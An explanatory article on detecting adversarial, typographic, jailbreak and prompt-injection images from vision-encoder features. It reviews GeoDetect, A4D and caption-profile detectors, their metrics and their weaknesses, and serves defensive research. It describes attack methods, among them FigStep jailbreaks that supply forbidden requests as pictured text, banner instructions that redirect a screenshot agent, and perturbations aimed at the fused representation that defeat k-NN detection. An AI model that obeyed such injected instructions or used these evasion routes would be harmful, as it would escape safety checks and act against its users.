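# Detecting adversarial, typographic and jailbreak images from the internal features of vision encoders

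## What are the attacks, and where could a detector sit?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Examples include chatbots that describe photographs and agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Most VLMs combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), with a language model, which processes those vectors together with the user's words. Whoever supplies the image therefore has some influence over the output. Security researchers have found many ways to abuse that influence, including changing pixels too slightly for people to notice and placing plain written instructions in a screenshot.

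One proposed way to detect such images is to examine the encoder's own vectors, which the model computes anyway. An attack might leave a trace in them, and the strength of that trace depends on the kind of attack and on which part of the model the detector reads.

### How an image becomes text

LLaVA-1.5, an open model, is a good example because it is simple and many later VLMs kept its layout. It combines an existing vision encoder called CLIP, a small projection layer and an existing language model (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*).

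Say a user uploads a photo of a dog and asks for the breed. The software crops the photo to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder is a Vision Transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted this design from language processing in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Each patch starts as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each). A learned linear map turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the network adds to it another learned vector that records the patch's position in the picture. An extra vector that belongs to no patch, the CLS token (short for "classification"), goes at the front of the sequence.

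All 577 vectors then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, an attention step updates every vector with information from all the others, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. By the last layer, the CLS token summarizes the whole image, while the patch vectors keep more local detail.

Next, the projection layer converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In the version of LLaVA-1.5 that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, it turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers each. The language model's input is just these vectors joined to the vectors for the question's text, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) sets out, so the model handles the picture much as if it were 576 extra words in front of the question.

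LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch vectors to its language model and drops the CLS token, whereas CLIP on its own uses only the CLS token. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared the two models using the same encoder weights. On captions that differ only in "left" and "right", where guessing gives 50%, CLIP chose correctly 49.0% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 96.6%. When they retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that its language model received only the CLS token, accuracy fell to 44.2%, compared with 84.5% for a version trained the same way on the patch vectors. So a detector that reads only the CLS token has less information than the language model, and could in principle miss an attack carried by patch information that the CLS token lacks.

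### CLIP and its descendants

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained both encoders on a matching task. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 images and their captions. Every image gets one vector and so does every caption; the usual name for such a vector is an embedding. The training procedure compares each image with each caption by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For image i the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

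Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and caption j, and τ is a learned scaling factor. The loss is small only when the true caption scores well above all the others. A matching loss runs from captions to images, and training minimises the average of the two. Per batch, that means pulling 32,768 true pairs together and pushing about a billion false pairs apart.

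The result is a shared space for pictures and words. To classify a photo as a dog or a cat, we embed "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and pick the phrase whose embedding is closer to the photo's. CLIP also learned to read some of the text that appears in images, presumably because captions often repeat it, and a few of its attention heads account for much of this ability.

CLIP-style encoders are popular in VLMs because their vectors already line up with language, so a small projection layer is enough to connect them. Liu and colleagues trained that layer on 558,000 image-text pairs, and the full training of their larger model took about a day on eight GPUs. Some direct evidence also suggests that these encoders work best. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 70 encoders with three language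 models and scores the resulting 210 small VLMs on 11 benchmarks. Two families of CLIP descendants, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, ranked highest. Yang and colleagues kept the encoders frozen, though, which probably favours encoders trained with text.

Many recent open models do the same. Google's Gemma 3 has a SigLIP-style encoder, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL starts with CLIP-style training. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL's successor starts from SigLIP 2.

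A detector built for CLIP would need changes to work on these models. SigLIP 2 has no CLS token (*CLIP Tricks You*, 2026), so a detector needs another summary of the image. Alibaba's Qwen team also trained the SigLIP 2 encoder further together with the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so its vectors will differ from those of the public checkpoint. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels inside the encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model, so a detector that reads only the encoder's final output would miss those features.

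### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small pixel change, often invisible to people, that an attacker computes in order to change the model's output. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, altered a photo of a military tank so that it looked the same to a person, but IBM's Granite-Vision described it as an ambulance. They tested four open VLMs, with a separate language model judging whether two descriptions matched. With each pixel allowed to move by at most 5% of the brightness range, the models gave a wrong description in at least 93% of attempts. Steering a model toward one particular unrelated image was much harder: success ranged from 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision. (They also tried limits of 10% and 20%, but at those sizes a careful viewer may well notice the noise.)

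A perturbation changes pixel values but leaves the objects and any writing in the scene the same. A detector can look for odd statistics in the pixels, or for encoder vectors that no longer fit the visible scene. The best encoder layer for this is not obvious. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that CLIP and SigLIP features emphasise meaning and discard texture and fine geometry. Traces of the noise itself may therefore fade toward the output while its effect on the meaning grows.

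A typographic attack is readable text placed in an image to mislead a model about its content. In the standard example, a model labels a clock as a taxi because the word "taxi" is next to it. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) took 1,162 photos of everyday objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, then covered the words to make clean copies. They tested 99 CLIP-style models on choosing between the object's name and the word on the note. On average, accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower on the attacked photos than on the clean copies.

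The pixels in a typographic attack are ordinary, so a search for strange pixel patterns will find nothing. The clue, if there is one, is text that disagrees with the scene. Defences against perturbations don't seem to help. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had hardened against perturbations. On real photos with misleading labels, these versions were 31.6% accurate, which was worse than ordinary CLIP.

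A visual jailbreak is an image made to get a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes FigStep, a method in which the attacker rephrases a forbidden request and supplies it as a picture of text. A model that refuses the typed request may comply with the pictured one. Other jailbreaks perturb the image's pixels. Zini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single optimised image jailbroke VLMs with safety training. Both kinds of jailbreak work through the meaning that reaches the language model, but a detector may have to recognise harmful content in one and faint noise in the other.

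Visual prompt injection uses instructions, hidden or visible in an image, to redirect a model from its user's task. For example, a user asks an agent to compare prices on a shopping page, and a banner in the screenshot contains an instruction to open a different website. The image doesn't need to look strange or harmful. Whether the instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for. If the same instruction were in the user's own to-do list, following it might be fine.

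These categories overlap because "perturbation" and "typographic" describe how the attacker alters the image, while "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" describe what the attacker wants. A detector with a high detection rate for "jailbreak images" may therefore only be detecting the same kind of noise, or large text, in all the test images.

### Three places for a detector

An input filter works on the image before the VLM processes it. It may transform the image, check it for suspicious patterns, or pass it to a separate model for inspection. It doesn't need access to the VLM's internals, so it also works for closed models. Its weakness is that a separate model can interpret an image differently from the VLM it protects.

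An encoder monitor reads the vision encoder's internal features or its output, including the output of the projection layer. It adds little computation, since the encoder runs anyway. But in the standard design the encoder receives only the image, and the user's question is added later, so the same image gives the same vectors whatever the user asked. The monitor therefore cannot tell the hostile banner from the harmless to-do list by comparing the image with the user's request.

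A hidden-state monitor reads the internal activations of the language model, where the image and question are combined. It has the most context and can also detect how the model is responding to the image. Results from Westerhoff and colleagues suggest why that could be useful. All the LLaVA models they tested use the same OpenAI encoder, yet sticky notes cut the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version by 41 points and that of the 34-billion version by 14. An encoder monitor might detect a misleading word, but how far the word misleads the model depends heavily on what comes after the encoder.

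Attackers often have good reason to target only the encoder. In the four VLMs that Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters, so computing a perturbation against it takes far less memory and time than computing one against the whole model. Encoders are also often public, and several systems may share one. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version. These attacks work by changing the encoder's output, so that output is a sensible place to look for them.

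Some VLMs have no vision encoder to monitor. Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling, which *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) lists among recent large systems, feed image patches to the language model without one. It is unclear how far this trend will go, since pretrained encoders still help with documents. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) found that seeing the image improved accuracy on digits in a document by 27.5 points with a pretrained encoder and by at most 3.4 points without one. However, those results came from short training runs, and the same paper reports that encoder-free models do pick up layout information at production scale.

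Other developers keep the vision encoder but don't start from CLIP. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that an encoder trained from scratch with the language model does about as well as a pretrained one for the same total compute, and that recent Kimi models take this approach. A monitor could still read such an encoder's features, but it would have no matching text encoder to compare the image with.

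### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each image a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system flags the image. The invented example below shows one detector at three thresholds, on 100 attack images and 100 clean ones.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 2 | 80% | 2% | 97.6% |
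| Medium | 90 | 5 | 90% | 5% | 94.7% |
| Low | 95 | 12 | 95% | 12% | 88.8% |

Recall is the share of attack images that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, which is 90 of 95 at the medium threshold. Precision depends on the mix of images as well as the detector, and it drops sharply when attacks are rare.

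FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks, which is 12% here. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds and is the probability that a random attack image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. The example contains 10,000 possible pairs of one attack image and one clean image, and if the attack image scores higher in 9,600 of them, the AUC is 96%. Even with that AUC, the detector flags 12 of 100 clean images at the threshold that catches 95 of the attacks.

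## Do perturbed images land in unusual regions of embedding space?

A perturbation that makes a model describe a tank as an ambulance has to change the encoder's output, because the language model gets no other information about the picture. The new output could look like that of an ordinary ambulance photo, in which case it wouldn't reveal the attack, or it could land in a region where ordinary photos rarely do. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GeoDetect* that perturbed images usually land in these unusual regions. Their detector therefore compares an image's embedding with those of clean reference images and flags the image if its embedding is too far from theirs.

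The idea is older than VLMs. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) introduced a detector for image classifiers that measures how an image's neighbours are spaced at each layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each class at each layer, then measured an image's distance to the nearest class. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that the neighbour-spacing measure was ineffective when the attacker computed the perturbation on a different network.

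CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels, so its embeddings are arranged differently from a classifier's features. It was therefore unclear whether scores developed for classifiers would work on CLIP.

### Four scores

GeoDetect draws a random batch of clean images (128 in the CLIP experiments) and measures the distance from each image's embedding to the test image's embedding, z. The k smallest distances, in increasing order, are r₁, …, rₖ.

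The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score is their average:

k-NN(z) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

With three neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. The experiments use k = 10.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how the distances are spaced:

LID(z) = −[ (1/k) Σⱼ ln(rⱼ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

For the same three neighbours, the logarithms are ln(2/4) = −0.693, ln(3/4) = −0.288 and ln(4/4) = 0. Their average is −0.327, so the LID is 1/0.327, or about 3.06. The LID estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet, which has dimension 2, and eight times as many in a solid block, which has dimension 3.

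LID depends only on the ratios between the distances. If all three distances double, the k-NN score doubles to 6 and the LID stays at 3.06. If the distances are instead 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the LID rises to about 19. A point well outside a cluster also has neighbours at nearly equal distances, so its LID is high.

The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much clean embeddings vary in each direction:

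M(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

Here μ is the average clean embedding and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how clean embeddings vary in every direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. An embedding 5 units from the average has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 if it is displaced in the first direction and 5 if it is displaced in the second.

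Kernel density estimation (KDE) puts a small Gaussian bump on every reference embedding and averages the heights of the bumps at z:

KDE(z) = (1/n) Σⱼ K(z − zⱼ)

A low density means that few clean images lie nearby, so here it is the low values that are suspicious.

The k-NN, Mahalanobis and KDE scores use only the image encoder's output, and each needs only one threshold. GeoDetect computes LID scores at several layers and combines them with logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on both clean and attacked images. These methods all run quickly. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) timed the k-NN version at 6.0 milliseconds per image on an A100 GPU, including the encoder, compared with 5.9 milliseconds for a basic check of the model's confidence.

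### Why an attack might leave the usual region

CLIP's embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that they vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that image embeddings lie on a thin, tilted ellipsoid shell centred well away from the origin, and that captions lie on a separate shell. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings vary substantially. For 5,000 photos in a large CLIP model, it was 95 out of 768. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report similar anisotropy in other vision-language models, and find it stronger than in a standard ImageNet classifier.

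Next, the theory models the attacker. It assumes that clean and attacked embeddings each follow a Gaussian distribution, and that the attacker wants to make the two distributions as different as possible. (The measure of difference is the KL divergence.) This is approximately the same as choosing the attacked embedding z′ to maximise

(z′ − z)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z′ − z)

which is the squared Mahalanobis length of the move. Moves in rarely used directions count for much more than moves in common ones. With a limit on the attack, the solution is

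z′ = λ (C + λI)⁻¹ z

where λ is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. The formula is easier to read one direction at a time: where clean embeddings have variance v, it multiplies the coordinate by λ/(v + λ). Take λ = 1. A direction with variance 9 keeps only 10% of its value, while a direction with variance 0.01 keeps 99%. The attacked embedding therefore loses most of what it had in the common directions, and the rare directions make up a larger share of what remains.

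Suppose that clean embeddings lie close to a manifold, a surface (possibly curved) with fewer dimensions than the space around it. *GeoDetect* presents a theorem that if every attacked embedding is more than three times as far from this surface as any clean embedding, then the attack increases an embedding's expected distance to a random clean embedding.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested this idea on a CLIP model with ImageNet-V2 photos. Attacked embeddings had more of their energy in the rarely used directions than clean ones, and rebuilding them from the ten main directions of clean data left a larger error. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) independently supports this with a two-dimensional projection of CLIP features, in which attacked images sit in isolated pockets far from the clean ones.

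Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, found that perturbed images' CLIP embeddings shift even when the perturbations were computed against other image classifiers. The average attacked embedding moved steadily further from the average clean one as the limit on pixel changes increased.

### Problems with the theory

The attacker in this theory tries to make an image's embedding as unusual as possible. Real attackers usually want a particular result, and a targeted attack may aim for an ordinary region of embedding space. If someone perturbs a tank photo until its embedding matches that of a typical ambulance photo, the new embedding will have many clean neighbours. The low success rates of Zini and colleagues' targeted attacks suggest that hitting a chosen target is harder, but this theory gives no reason to expect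 GeoDetect to flag the attacks that succeed.

The Gaussian assumption is also wrong, at least for whole datasets. Ahnouch and Elaachak compared embeddings from six encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP models, with artificial Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. The Mahalanobis distances of the real embeddings were 5.9 to 7.6 times as spread out as those of the artificial data. In one CLIP model, a threshold set to flag 1% of images under the Gaussian assumption would flag 31%. Levi and Gilboa had already called the normal distribution "a crude approximation". *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) instead models the space as a mixture of many clusters of meaning.

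Hasanebrahimi and colleagues respond that non-Gaussian data can look Gaussian within a small neighbourhood. This is a reasonable defence of k-NN and LID, which only use nearby points, but it works less well for the Mahalanobis score, which uses a single mean and covariance for all the clean data. In practice this problem does limited harm, because GeoDetect sets its thresholds from labelled examples, not Gaussian tail probabilities. Ahnouch and Elaachak likewise found that the Mahalanobis distance ranks images well even though its Gaussian thresholds are very inaccurate.

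The condition γ > 3α is harder to defend, because the supporting lemma shows only that attacked embeddings lie further from the manifold than clean ones (γ > α). The theorem doesn't cover an attack that moves embeddings to twice the clean limit. The checks on ImageNet-V2 photos show that attacked embeddings move in the expected direction, but they don't establish a factor of three.

Weak attacks may well leave an image's embedding short of the region where strong attacks tend to end up. Krakover and colleagues tested a simple detector that measures how close an embedding is to that region. Its AUC was 94% for FGSM, a one-step attack that changes pixels by the full amount allowed. The AUC was 66% for Carlini-Wagner and 67% for DeepFool, which both search for a very small change that still fools the classifier.

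An embedding can also be far from the manifold without being unusually far from a typical clean embedding. If clean embeddings were spread over the surface of a hollow ball, the centre would be a full radius from the surface, yet closer to a typical surface point than another random surface point would be. CLIP's image embeddings have roughly this shape. In the smaller CLIP model that Levi and Gilboa studied, they lie about 7.6 from their average, with a standard deviation of only 0.4, while two random embeddings are roughly 10.7 apart. An attack that pushed an embedding toward the average would move it off the manifold but reduce its typical distance to the embeddings of clean images.

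The theory's formula has a similar problem. Every factor λ/(v + λ) is less than 1, so every coordinate shrinks toward zero. If clean embeddings were centred on zero, this attack would bring an image closer to the others on average. CLIP's embeddings are not centred on zero, so the theorem's conclusion could still hold, but it would then depend on where their centre lies as well as on anisotropy. The conclusion does hold if the clean embeddings lie on a flat surface and the attack moves an image perpendicular to it, because this increases the image's distance from every other embedding. Whether real attacks move images this way is an empirical question.

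Some perturbed images clearly don't have to land in unusual regions. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes a small optimised perturbation that moved an AI-generated picture far along CLIP's main directions but left it looking almost unchanged. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' own data also show a marked shift in the main directions, alongside the one in the rare directions. Earlier work on classifiers is consistent with this. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for attacks that stay approximately on the data manifold than for attacks that leave it. That result is only suggestive here, because it concerns the data itself and not CLIP's embeddings.

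### Detection rates for attacks on the encoder

The experiments cover four models. Two are versions of CLIP, one with a Vision Transformer and one with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, have separate image and text encoders followed by a multimodal encoder that combines their outputs.

The team tested classification on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Food-101, and photo-caption matching on Flickr30K and COCO. Each image attack ran for ten steps and could change a pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Sep-Attack perturbs only the image, and Co-Attack also changes one token of the text. The team mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, used 80% for calibration and tested on the rest.

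The baseline, MCM, compares the image with the text of each possible label and treats the image as suspicious if its best match is weak. The table gives AUC for Sep-Attack on ImageNet, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Score | Convolutional CLIP, attack on image encoder | ALBEF, attack on image encoder | ALBEF, attack on fused representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM baseline | 86.10% (60.35%) | 92.15% (25.38%) | 63.03% (97.59%) |
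| k-NN | 99.65% (1.62%) | 98.60% (7.23%) | 51.92% (93.61%) |
| LID | 99.31% (1.87%) | 91.85% (29.41%) | 78.77% (67.68%) |
| Mahalanobis | 96.62% (9.32%) | 99.94% (0.20%) | 81.41% (64.82%) |
| KDE | 98.72% (7.24%) | 96.78% (16.93%) | 66.83% (81.75%) |

The geometric scores detect attacks on the image encoder very well. On the convolutional CLIP, all four clearly beat the baseline, and they separated clean and attacked images perfectly on the two CIFAR datasets. MCM's AUC on CIFAR-100 was 41%, worse than chance, so attacked images tended to match some label more strongly than clean ones did. A confident prediction is therefore poor evidence that an image is clean. Co-Attack gave similar results, and in the caption-matching tests k-NN's AUC was at least 99.5% on both versions of CLIP.

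No score was best in every setting. The k-NN score did best on the convolutional CLIP, and Mahalanobis did best on ALBEF. LID was weaker on caption matching with ALBEF and TCL, where catching 95% of the attacks on the image encoder meant also flagging about 36% to 44% of clean COCO images.

These conditions still favour the detector. The attacks target the same embedding that three of the four scores measure, and they use one fixed pixel limit. Krakover and colleagues found smaller shifts at smaller limits, so the near-perfect figures may not hold for fainter perturbations. The attackers also did not try to evade the detector, and the k-NN score performs far worse against attackers who do.

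Even k-NN's FPR95 of 1.62% on ImageNet with the convolutional CLIP could cause problems for a large service. If it received a million clean images a day, it would wrongly flag about 16,000 of them.

In these tests, the clean images come from the same dataset as the reference images, but a public chatbot receives receipts, memes, X-rays and screenshots. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured how strongly unfamiliar but harmless images stand out, using an ordinary CLIP encoder and COCO's everyday scenes as the reference. The Mahalanobis distance separated COCO photos from five other datasets, including pets, flowers and house numbers, with an AUC of 89.5%, compared with 68.8% for a k-NN distance. With CIFAR-100 as the reference, the AUCs rose to 94.7% for Mahalanobis and 89.5% for k-NN.

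These scores measure how unusual an image is, and an image can be unusual without being an attack. Images full of writing may be a particular problem. Levi and Gilboa noticed that sketches covered in text tend to have a low average similarity to other images. An agent that works from screenshots would probably need screenshots as its reference images, and perhaps separate sets for different kinds of application.

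### When the attack targets the fused representation

Detection is worst when the attacker targets the output of ALBEF's multimodal encoder instead of its image encoder. The multimodal encoder combines the image encoder's output with the text. Perturbations optimised to disturb this fused representation lower k-NN's AUC on ImageNet from 98.60% to 51.92%, barely better than guessing. At the threshold that catches 95% of these attacks, k-NN also flags 94% of clean images.

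k-NN also fails on caption matching. On ALBEF, its AUC was 55% for Flickr30K and 57% for COCO. On TCL, it was 33% and 34%. AUCs below 50% mean that attacked images usually lay *closer* to their clean neighbours than ordinary images did, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A developer could instead flag images with unusually low scores, but would then miss attacks on the image encoder, which raise the score.

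The image encoder's output does contain some evidence of perturbation, though. The Mahalanobis score, computed from the same output as k-NN, reached 81% on ImageNet and at least 99% on each of the four other classification datasets. It probably does better because it gives extra weight to rarely used directions, whereas k-NN treats all directions alike, so normal variation can hide a small shift. This fits GeoDetect's claim that perturbations leave traces in those directions, but it doesn't support its claim that attacked images end up further from clean ones overall.

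Using features from a later stage also helps, at least compared with k-NN. LID, which uses several layers of the image encoder plus the multimodal encoder, reached 79% on ImageNet and between 74% and 85% on caption matching, where it scored far above k-NN. But at 95% recall on ImageNet, both LID and Mahalanobis flag about two-thirds of clean images, which is far too many for practical use.

In a chatbot such as LLaVA, the language model combines the image and text information. An attacker with access to the whole model can optimise the pixels for a particular answer. The encoder's output only has to change enough to produce that answer, so it need not move far from the embeddings of normal images.

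ALBEF is a much smaller model that combines image and text differently, so its 52% can't be used as an estimate for current VLMs. Still, ImageNet was the hardest of the five classification datasets for k-NN and has the widest range of subjects. The images people upload to a chatbot are even more varied. GeoDetect seems best suited to attackers who target only the encoder, which many do because it takes less compute. Against attacks on the whole model, a low distance score is weak evidence that an image is safe.

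## Can text prompts or slight changes to the image expose a perturbation?

The scores in GeoDetect compare an image with other images. CLIP places captions in the same space as images, so a detector can also measure how well an image matches a phrase such as "An image with noise". It can also change the image slightly and measure how far its embedding moves. Some of these detectors reach AUCs above 95% on many common attacks, but it is unclear how much of this comes from recognising attacks rather than reacting to noise.

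### Ten captions about noise

Krakover and colleagues built a detector called A4D from ten captions, including "An image with corrupted pixels", "An image with high-frequency noise" and "An image with adversarial perturbations". CLIP's text encoder embeds the captions only once, in advance.

Calibration takes 200 clean images from the same source as the images to be checked. A4D computes the similarity of each image to each caption, then rescales each caption's similarities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Next, principal component analysis finds the direction in which the 200 images differ most. This gives each caption a weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The score of a new image is

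s = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₁₀u₁₀

where uⱼ is the image's rescaled similarity to caption j and wⱼ is that caption's weight. If the ten weights were equal (0.316 each) and an image was two standard deviations above average on every caption, it would score 6.3.

This is a slightly strange way to choose weights, because they reflect how clean images differ from one another, not how attacks change them. A principal component also has no natural sign, so the developer has to decide whether high or low scores are suspicious. Still, the method did a little better than simpler rules. Averaged over seven attacks on one classifier, its AUC was 92.5%, compared with 91.0% for a plain average across captions.

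The attacks in these tests targeted four ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP. FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, BIM and Square could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Carlini-Wagner (CW) and DeepFool, the two minimal-change attacks, had no such limit. The table gives A4D's AUC in percent.

| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.6 | 94.7 | 99.2 | 93.8 |
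| PGD | 99.7 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 95.4 |
| AutoAttack | 99.8 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| BIM | 99.4 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 83.2 |
| Square | 93.6 | 95.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CW | 78.0 | 86.3 | 77.3 | 62.8 |
| DeepFool | 77.6 | 85.6 | 78.6 | 63.5 |

A4D does very well on most attacks but poorly on CW and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues think this is because CLIP is sensitive to added noise, while the perturbations from these two attacks don't look much like noise and mostly follow edges already in the image. To check this, they correlated the edges in each perturbation with the edges in the image, and the correlation was higher for CW and DeepFool.

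The team also tested a much older technique, a wavelet noise estimator, which measures fine-grained noise without interpreting the image's content. Its AUC for FGSM was 99.6% on Wide-ResNet, the same as A4D's, and 5 points higher than A4D's on ResNet34. So for the attacks that are easiest to detect, CLIP adds little to a basic measurement of noise. CLIP does help with other attacks, since the wavelet method was no better than chance on CW and DeepFool and scored 57% to 70% on Square.

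A4D's figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Krakover and colleagues chose the captions by hand, based on how well they worked on validation images that included attacks. The choice matters a lot, since the obvious caption "A noisy image" was nearly useless. For DeiT-Small, the validation results also match the final results to two decimal places on all seven attacks, so the team may have used the same images to design and test the detector. They name a second dataset of street surfaces, published after CLIP, as a check that CLIP had not seen the test images in training, but they give no separate results for it.

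The bigger gap for a VLM built on CLIP is that these tests include no attacks on CLIP itself. CLIP is only used to check images meant to fool another model. An attacker who targets the VLM's own encoder would directly change the embedding that A4D uses.

### A profile of 70 ordinary captions

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack CLIP itself and compare each image with 70 general prompts, none of which mentions noise. The prompts cover animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The idea is that a perturbation that makes CLIP classify a ship as a frog will probably also change the image's similarity to many other prompts, producing a pattern that a real photo of a frog wouldn't. Their detector computes 43 measurements from the 70 similarities and gives them to a small neural network trained on clean and attacked images.

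Thirty of the measurements summarise the seven categories. For each category, the detector records the total of the positive similarities, the average, the spread and the highest value, which makes 28. The other two are the entropy, which measures how evenly the total is shared among the categories, and the top category's lead over the second. The network has to learn from differences between categories that can be tiny. For one CIFAR-10 photo, the entropy was 1.923, while a perfectly even split would give 1.946.

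Eight more measurements come from a graph that links each prompt to the prompts most similar to it in meaning. Related prompts should get similar scores, and the graph's energy measures how badly they disagree:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

The sum runs over linked pairs of prompts, sᵢ is the image's similarity to prompt i, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. If a photo scores 0.25 and 0.24 for two dog-related prompts joined by a link of strength 1, the pair adds 0.0001 to the energy. If the second score drops to 0.15, the pair adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. Four other measurements show whether the differences between linked scores are concentrated in a few prompts or spread across the graph. The remaining three describe what happens when the detector repeatedly moves each score 15% of the way toward the average of its neighbours.

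Two measurements, called residuals, compare the scores in the image's two strongest categories with those of clean images. They use the same kind of distance as GeoDetect's Mahalanobis score, but apply it to caption similarities instead of the embedding. Another two measure stability, meaning how much the embedding and the caption similarities change when the image is slightly altered. The detector makes three altered copies for this, using changes such as a small shift, mild blur or a contrast adjustment.

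The 43rd measurement is the length of the image embedding. But the paper defines this embedding as scaled to length 1, so as written the measurement is the same for every image and can't help detect a perturbation.

The tests cover three datasets, three CLIP-style encoders and five attacks. Three of the attacks are PGD and its close relatives MI-FGSM and AutoAttack. The fourth is a version of CW that must fool CLIP by a set margin. The fifth, Flow, warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. In the standard test, a separate detector is trained for each attack. In the transfer test, the detector is trained only on PGD and tested on the other four attacks. The table shows the lowest and highest AUC across attacks and encoders, along with the result of using only CLIP's confidence in its predicted label to detect attacks.

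| Dataset | Standard | Trained on PGD only | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.68–99.95% | 90.35–97.84% | 65.89–95.83% |
| STL-10 | 95.38–99.76% | 90.13–98.52% | 58.27–91.22% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 91.04–99.95% | 90.13–99.81% | 68.05–99.98% |

The transfer results are good, but success on MI-FGSM and AutoAttack is not very surprising. On Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack ran in a fallback mode of 20 repeated small steps, which makes it very similar to PGD. CW and Flow are harder tests, especially Flow, whose perturbations are very different from PGD's. AUC on these two attacks was still strong, ranging from 90.13% to 98.71%.

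On Tiny-ImageNet, the profile is often unnecessary, because confidence alone had a higher AUC in 6 of the 15 combinations of attack and encoder. With ViT-B/16, confidence scored at least 99.4% on every attack and beat the profile on four of the five. Against CW on ViT-B/32, it scored 99.5% and the profile scored 91.7%. But the profile is more consistent. For Flow on the ConvNeXt encoder, confidence scored 68% and the profile scored 99%, and confidence was far worse than the profile throughout STL-10.

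Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested which measurements matter by removing groups of them, using PGD on CIFAR-10. With the category measurements alone, recall was 74.10% at a 5% false positive rate. Adding the two residuals to these raised it to 76.45%, and adding the eight graph measurements instead raised it to 83.95%. The two stability measurements, which come from altering the image, helped most, raising it to 88.25%. With all 43 measurements, recall was 92.85%, and leaving out the residuals and the embedding length lowered it by less than one point.

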